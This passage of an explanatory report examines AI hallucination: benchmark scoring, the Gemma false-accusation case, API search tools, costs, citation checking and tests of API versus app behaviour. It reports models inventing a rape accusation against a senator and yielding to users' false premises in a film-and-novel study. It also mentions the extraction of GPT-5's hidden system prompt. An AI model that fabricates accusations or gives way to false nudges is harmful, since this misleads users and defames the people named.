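The net score uses a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50%. The hallucination rate is the guessing rate, $W/(W+A)$, with partly correct answers added to the denominator.

When the test first appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model refusing every question would have come fourth. Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, but 36 of the 40 models tested by then had not scored above zero.

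The latest results come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. The company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower as a result, so scores from the two versions shouldn't be ranked together. Even on the harder version, the top net score is 54, from Gemini 4 Carbon. The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, from Gemini 4 Argon, compared with a low of 17% in an earlier set of Artificial Analysis results on the original version.

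The published figures for two of the leading models make it possible to work out roughly what happened to every 100 questions on version 1.1:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |

Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so the model got 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is that 22% divided by the 32% it didn't get right, or about 69%. A headline using this number could easily suggest that the model is wrong most of the time, when it has the highest accuracy on the test.

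The hallucination rate misleads because it is a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and that number shrinks as the model learns more. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much weaker model, got 16% of the original questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, which also means it answered 22% of all questions wrong. The two Claude models took different versions of the test, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the same share of false answers can produce a rate of 26% or 69%.

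When Claude Fable 5.1 lacks the full answer, it gives a false one about seven times in ten. This hallucination rate should matter more than the share of all questions answered wrongly to someone who asks about obscure subjects, such as little-known chemists. The reverse is true for someone who asks mostly about well-documented subjects.

A very low hallucination rate can also be misleading. Gemini 4 Argon isn't among the top three on net score, so its score is at most 46. Since its hallucination rate is 4%, its accuracy is at most about 48%. It gave at most 4 false answers per 100 questions, but it left at least half of the questions without a fully correct answer. We can't tell from the scores how many of those it could have answered.

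Size alone doesn't explain how well a model abstains. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models had more knowledge but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. OpenAI suggests that it can be easier for a small model to recognize its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to assess whether it has learned enough to answer.

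Leaderboards have started to give some credit for avoiding hallucination. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's main index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, turning one abstention per 100 questions into a right answer would add about 0.09 points to the index, and turning it into a wrong answer would subtract about 0.12. Guessing would raise the index on average only when the model was more than roughly 58% confident. OpenAI's paper recommends this kind of change to main scoreboards, though here it affects a small part of one index.

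### Hedged answers and missing tools

Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained discards useful information. The instructions for AA-Omniscience's grader include a question about who first proposed a well-known philosophical thought experiment. The sample reply is that the model doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, yet the reply counts as not attempted and gets no credit, although a reader could check two names in a minute.

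Under the same rule, a model could put "I don't know, but it could be..." before every doubtful date and never lose a point, though a careless reader might still copy a wrong date. Kalai and colleagues concede that three categories are too simple for hedged language. Damani and colleagues handle the problem better by scoring a stated probability. A wrong guess stated at 30% lowers the model's score, and one stated at 90% lowers it much more.

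Another objection is that closed-book tests leave out search, which most consumer apps provide. A model that can look up the chemist's birthday has less need to know it, so a poor score may be a weak guide to the errors an app user sees. Jackson and colleagues answer that a model needs some knowledge to search well, such as what an acronym means before it uses one in a query. They add that an overconfident model may not search when it should. Kale's experiments support this, since the models answered some questions about changed facts from memory and got all of them wrong. The objection doesn't apply to someone running downloaded weights with no search tool, because they use the model under the same conditions as the test.

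## What have developers done for people who bypass the consumer app?

Developers mostly leave API users to restore the missing layers themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell search and citations as optional extras. OpenAI also appears to have added a few hidden instructions to API calls, and Google restricts its developer tools to professional use. Of these measures, search has by far the best-measured effect on false answers.

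### The Gemma case

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models, the smallest of which has 270 million parameters and can run on a phone. Until the end of October 2025, people could also try Gemma in AI Studio, a Google developer site, after confirming that they were developers. VentureBeat describes the site as more beginner-friendly than Vertex AI, Google's other platform for building with its models.

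In a letter to Google's chief executive on 30 October, Blackburn (2025), a Republican senator from Tennessee, quoted Gemma's answer to the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Gemma described an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign and linked to news articles about it. According to Blackburn, nobody had ever made such an accusation, the campaign took place in 1998, and the links led to error pages or unrelated stories. She asked Google whether the fault lay in the training data, the fine-tuning or how the finished model was run.

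Google removed Gemma from AI Studio the next day but kept it available through the API. Google said non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, and that it had never intended the model as a consumer tool. Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) reports on the letter that Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, sent Blackburn a week later. Bhatia called the answers a technical problem common to all large language models. He added that problems arise when consumers use small open models, which Google doesn't design as factual assistants, and when users enter a misleading premise.

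Blackburn rejected this on 19 November. She wrote that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of other applications, so removing Gemma from one website had not contained the model. She also reported that Gemini, Google's main assistant, didn't invent an accusation when asked the same question. She argued that this proved Google knew how to prevent such answers and had chosen to release Gemma without the safeguards.

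The removal made the public less likely to mistake Gemma for a reference tool, the problem Google had identified. But it didn't change the weights, so a developer who sent the same question through the API the next day could have received the same kind of answer. Google also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so it could only partly meet Blackburn's demand to shut the model down.

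Google's remark about misleading premises doesn't fit this case well. The question didn't state that anyone had accused Blackburn, and "no" would have been a complete and correct answer. The wording may still have led the model to invent an accusation, because people mostly write such a question about a politician when there is an accusation to discuss. Her name is also familiar enough that it may not have triggered the model's tendency to decline questions about unknown people.

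The comparison with Gemini is weaker evidence than Blackburn suggests. Gemini differs from Gemma in size and training as well as in its product layers, so one good answer can't show which difference mattered. By mid-November, a model with search could also have found news stories reporting that Gemma had made up the accusation. A better test would be to ask Gemma and Gemini the same question, each with and without search, about many politicians who had received no such publicity.

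The same test could be used to examine Blackburn's charge that Google's models are biased against conservatives. Her first letter gives only two specific examples, both about conservatives. Bhatia suggested asking Gemma about people with other political views or none, which is a reasonable check if someone runs it on enough names. But if Gemma invented crimes for everyone at the same rate, it would be unbiased and still just as harmful to the people it named.

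### Search through the API

An API user can get search from all three companies. Anthropic's *Web search tool* gives an example close to the question about the little-known chemist, in which a user wants to know when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born:

1. The developer's program sends the question to Claude and lists web search among the tools it may use.
2. Claude decides to search and writes the query "claude shannon birth date".
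3. Anthropic runs the search and gives Claude the results, each with an address, a title and the date of the site's last update.
4. Claude searches again if it needs to, then answers. Each citation includes the page's address and title and up to 150 characters of its text.

A request for an obscure fact can fail at the second step. Anthropic says that Claude looks up recent events, prices, and details about people or organisations that might have changed, but answers questions about established facts from memory. A birthday never changes, so the outcome for the chemist depends on whether Claude recognises that it lacks the date. A developer can encourage Claude to search more readily by adding a line to the system prompt.

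The three services differ in how they return citations and what they charge:

| | OpenAI (Responses API) | Anthropic (Messages API) | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Off until the developer adds it | Off until the developer adds it | Off until the developer adds it |
| Who decides to search | The model | The model | The model |
| Citations | In the text by default, and also as data | Always on, with a short excerpt from the page | As separate data, which the developer's code must turn into links |
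| Price per 1,000 searches | $10, plus the text of the results at the model's usual price | $10, plus the text of the results at the model's usual price | $14 for Gemini 3 models, after 5,000 free searches a month |

OpenAI also runs an older interface, Chat Completions, in which the search model always searches the web before it replies. That would remove the errors Kale found when models skipped a search. But OpenAI recommends Chat Completions only to developers who already depend on it, and it lacks newer controls such as a list of permitted websites. In the newer interface, developers still using GPT-5 can't use search with reasoning effort at its lowest setting, which someone might choose to save time.

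Some behaviors could surprise developers. In Managed Agents, a separate Anthropic service for longer tasks, search is on by default but comes without citations. In the ordinary API, a request returns a success status even when a search within it fails, and the error message appears in the body of the response. A program that checks only the status could therefore show users an answer that Claude wrote without any search results.

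Google returns the model's text, the search queries it ran, the pages it found, and a map linking passages of the text to those pages. Google publishes sample code that uses this map to insert numbered links. Unless the developer runs similar code, the reader sees the answer without sources.

### What a search costs

The listed price of a search can be a small part of what the developer pays. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a charge of one cent per search, but the developer also pays for the model to read the results. Suppose a search returns 8,000 tokens, the fixed amount OpenAI bills users of two older small models. Reading those results costs 8 cents with GPT-6 Astra, which is listed at $10 per million input tokens, and less than a tenth of a cent with GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest current model.

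The cost also depends on the number of searches. Claude typically runs one to three for a single fact and may run ten or more for a comparison. Anthropic lets developers cap the number, and newer Claude models can write code to filter the results, so the developer pays for less irrelevant text. One search for each of a million requests would cost $10,000 at OpenAI's or Anthropic's price, plus the cost of tokens.

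Google charges for every query that a Gemini 3 model sends to its search engine, and one user request can lead to several. In *Gemini 3.x Search Grounding*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer reported that fewer than 500 prompts had produced well over 5,000 searches. That averages more than ten searches, or over 14 cents, per prompt once the free allowance is used up. Other uses may need far fewer searches.

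Prices have fallen since Google introduced the service, though by less than it seems. The Decoder's *Google adds search to Gemini API with premium pricing* gives the original price as $35 per 1,000 searches. Google still bills Gemini 2.5 and older models by the prompt, regardless of how many searches a prompt needs. If the original price worked the same way, a prompt that led to three searches cost 3.5 cents then and costs 4.2 cents now on newer models.

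Most Gemini models don't offer search on the API's free tier, although users can test it in AI Studio. A hobbyist with a free key will therefore usually get answers from the model's memory alone. These users probably also have the least time and money to build other safeguards.

Google lists fewer hallucinations among the benefits of its search tool but gives no figure. The best independent evidence for search through an API comes from HalluHard, where search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate.

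### Checking an answer against its sources

Developers can use citations to check answers automatically. A program splits an answer into claims, fetches the page cited for each, and uses a second model to check whether the page supports the claim. It can then remove the claims that fail or send them to a person. OpenAI also supplies a list of every page the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of cited pages, so the program can look for support in the other pages too.

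Citations alone don't verify an answer, because the same system produces both. In Oumi's tests of Google's AI Overviews, the linked passages did not support about a third of the claims.

HalluHard used a second model to judge whether sources supported claims, and it agreed with people about 88% of the time, more often than a method that read only search snippets. Anthropic's 150-character excerpts are closer to snippets, so a program that relied on them would probably make more mistakes than one that fetched the whole page.

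A checker with an 88% agreement rate can still reject many sound claims when most claims are sound. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, of which 20 lack support, and the checker is right 88% of the time about both kinds. It will catch about 18 of the unsupported claims, but it will also reject about 10 of the 80 supported ones, so more than a third of the claims it removes will be supported. This may be worthwhile for a tool that summarises drug interactions, while a search assistant for shoppers might do better with a visible warning.

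These figures show how often the judge agreed with people. They don't measure how many fewer false answers would reach users if a product included such a check. Even a perfect checker would pass a false claim that appeared in the source, such as the BBC host's invented hot-dog-eating championship.

Google's rules may also limit how developers can correct answers. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbids developers to modify search-based answers, or mix other content into them, without written permission. On a plain reading, a developer couldn't delete an unsupported sentence or place a warning beside it. Google does allow a program to send an answer back to be improved and show only the final version, so a developer could still act on a failed check by asking the model to try again.

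### Guidance and hidden instructions

Much of the guidance that comes with these tools is about which pages the model reads. OpenAI lets developers limit a search to up to 100 websites or block up to 100. Its sample code for a question about the drug semaglutide allows sites such as PubMed and the World Health Organization and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. OpenAI also advises developers to use a reasoning model for questions that need several sources, because these models can refine their searches as they read the results.

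A list of permitted sites addresses a common problem, since many of the errors Kale studied came from poor queries or sources. But a strict list could leave the model with pages it can't open, such as the research papers that models couldn't read in HalluHard. OpenAI gives no figures for how its filters affect accuracy, so a developer would have to test a list before trusting it.

OpenAI supplies some help automatically, such as the date in GPT-5's hidden prompt. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, reproduces a longer text of the prompt that another user extracted. The text describes the model as "an AI assistant accessed via an API" and adds that a program may need to read its output. It also sets a default wordiness of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, which developers or users can override with their own length requirements.

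Willison suspected the text was accurate. When he asked GPT-5 about its wordiness setting without mentioning a number, the reply was "about 3/10". This supports his suspicion only modestly, because a model without such a setting might have produced a similar figure.

The extracted text gives the date but not the model's training cutoff, and it doesn't tell the model to admit uncertainty. Its preference for short answers, set by default at 3 out of 10, could even do some harm, as requests for brevity did in Giskard's test. That default is milder than the test's instructions, though, and its effect on GPT-5's errors is unknown. A developer worried about false premises can ask for longer answers, and that request should override the default.

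Willison asked OpenAI to document the hidden prompt, because he wanted to know everything that goes into the model.

### Restricting who may use developer tools

Google has also tried to keep consumers away from its developer tools. Its March 2026 terms reserve AI Studio and the Gemini API for developers who build with its models "for professional or business purposes, not for consumer use." Developers are responsible for choosing suitable "factuality tools" and may not use the services in clinical practice or to give medical advice. The terms also warn that the services may produce inaccurate content.

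Google seems to have added the restriction on consumers soon after the Gemma case. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, another thread on Google's forum, users compared archived copies of the terms. One found no such clause in the 20 November 2025 version, and another found it in the 18 December version. The timing suggests a link to the Gemma case, but Google may have had other reasons.

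The same thread suggests that the clause has had little effect on who uses the site. Commenters complained that a new safety filter erased finished answers and disrupted their creative writing and role-play, and one had been spending three or four hours a day in AI Studio. They are a small, self-selected group, but some were surprised to learn about the clause months after Google added it, so it can't have affected how they used the model before then.

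Terms like these may settle who is responsible for a false answer, but they don't make false answers less likely. They also don't stop consumers from using apps that developers build on the Gemini API, and they don't cover someone who runs downloaded Gemma weights on a laptop, since that person is using neither service. Blackburn's complaint about other applications built on Gemma would therefore still apply even if everyone obeyed the terms.

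### What OpenAI asks of people who run gpt-oss

A developer that releases open weights loses all control of the product layers. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of gpt-oss that it can't add protections or withdraw access after release. It called the document a model card instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build and maintain the systems around the models.

OpenAI published closed-book error rates for both models and for o4-mini, which it offers through its own API and products. PersonQA consists of questions about people. The figures are shares of all questions that the model answered wrongly:

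| Model | SimpleQA | PersonQA |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.4% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.2% | 49.1% |
| o4-mini | 75.0% | 36.1% |

PersonQA is closer to the question about Blackburn, and even the larger gpt-oss model gave false answers to about half of its questions. The smaller model answered at most 8.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly. OpenAI didn't write either test to resemble everyday use, so someone who asks about famous people should see far fewer errors.

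OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b is nearly as accurate as o4-mini on the company's main tests of reasoning and knowledge, but its error rate on PersonQA is 13 points higher. A developer who compared the models only on reasoning could miss this difference. All three models answered without browsing, so the comparison reflects what they had learned and how readily they declined to answer, not the effect of product layers.

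OpenAI's main remedy is to train the models to use a browsing tool, which lets them search, open pages and find information from after their knowledge cutoff of June 2024. OpenAI supplies only basic reference software for the tool, and whoever runs the model has to connect it and announce the tool in the system prompt. OpenAI also asks people to follow its chat format closely, which includes removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation before each new turn.

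The model card contains some evidence of what tools add, though for accuracy on hard academic questions rather than for hallucination. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects, tools raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b from 14.9% to 19.0% at the highest reasoning level, and that of gpt-oss-20b from 10.9% to 17.3%. On the science questions of GPQA, the gains were 0.8 and 2.7 points. The smaller model gained more on both tests, as o4-mini did when it could search for biographies. The tools included both browsing and running Python code, and the results don't separate the two, so some of the improvement may come from Python.

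OpenAI gives no estimate of how many false answers the extra safeguards it recommends would prevent.

### Do tests through an API show what app users see?

Researchers often test models through APIs because they can send thousands of questions automatically. In 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between journalists and academics, used APIs to ask several models questions about voting in the United States and found many of the answers inaccurate. Some of the models' developers objected that the results didn't represent what people would have experienced in their consumer apps.

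That objection is valid but limited. An app may search the web, add a system prompt or send voters to an official website, and a test through an API with none of these layers can't measure their effect. The test also used models from early 2024, which are long out of date, so its results no longer describe the app or the API.

API tests represent what developers start from when they build their own products. Many of these products are for ordinary consumers, who may not know which company's model they are using or whether it has search. Google tells developers to choose their own factuality tools, which implies that the API alone doesn't provide all they need. A company can reasonably say that an API test doesn't describe its own app, but the test is still fair evidence of the risk in other developers' apps that add nothing to the model.

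The Rochester Institute of Technology's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a study, led by the institute, in which researchers asked five models more than 40,000 questions about 1,000 popular films and 1,000 popular novels. Each model generated true and false statements about a work, judged whether its own statements were true, and then responded to a user who pressed it to accept a false one. For example, the user asked "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" about films that contain no such scene.

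None of the models was fully consistent with its own earlier judgements. Claude resisted the nudges best, ChatGPT and Grok did moderately well, and Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time. After a second nudge about Hitler, agreement with the false claim rose by 28%. The researchers cautioned that the web versions may behave differently from the API versions. The results use the names of consumer products, so a reader could easily mistake them for a ranking of the apps.

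The app versions might have done better, since a model with search could look up the plot of a film. But GPT-5 had search in the BBC news test and still accepted most of the false details. An app's system prompt could also help or hurt, depending on whether it encourages the model to correct users or to please them. It is therefore uncertain whether the app versions would have done better or worse, and by how much.

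Blackburn's comparison between Gemma and the Gemini app can't settle the matter, because it involved two different models. A direct test would send the same questions to one version of a model on the same day, both through the consumer app and outside it, using new app accounts with no saved history. It would also repeat each question and record whether the app had searched. ChatGPT denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured and later answered correctly, so a researcher who asked only once could have reported either answer as what app users see.
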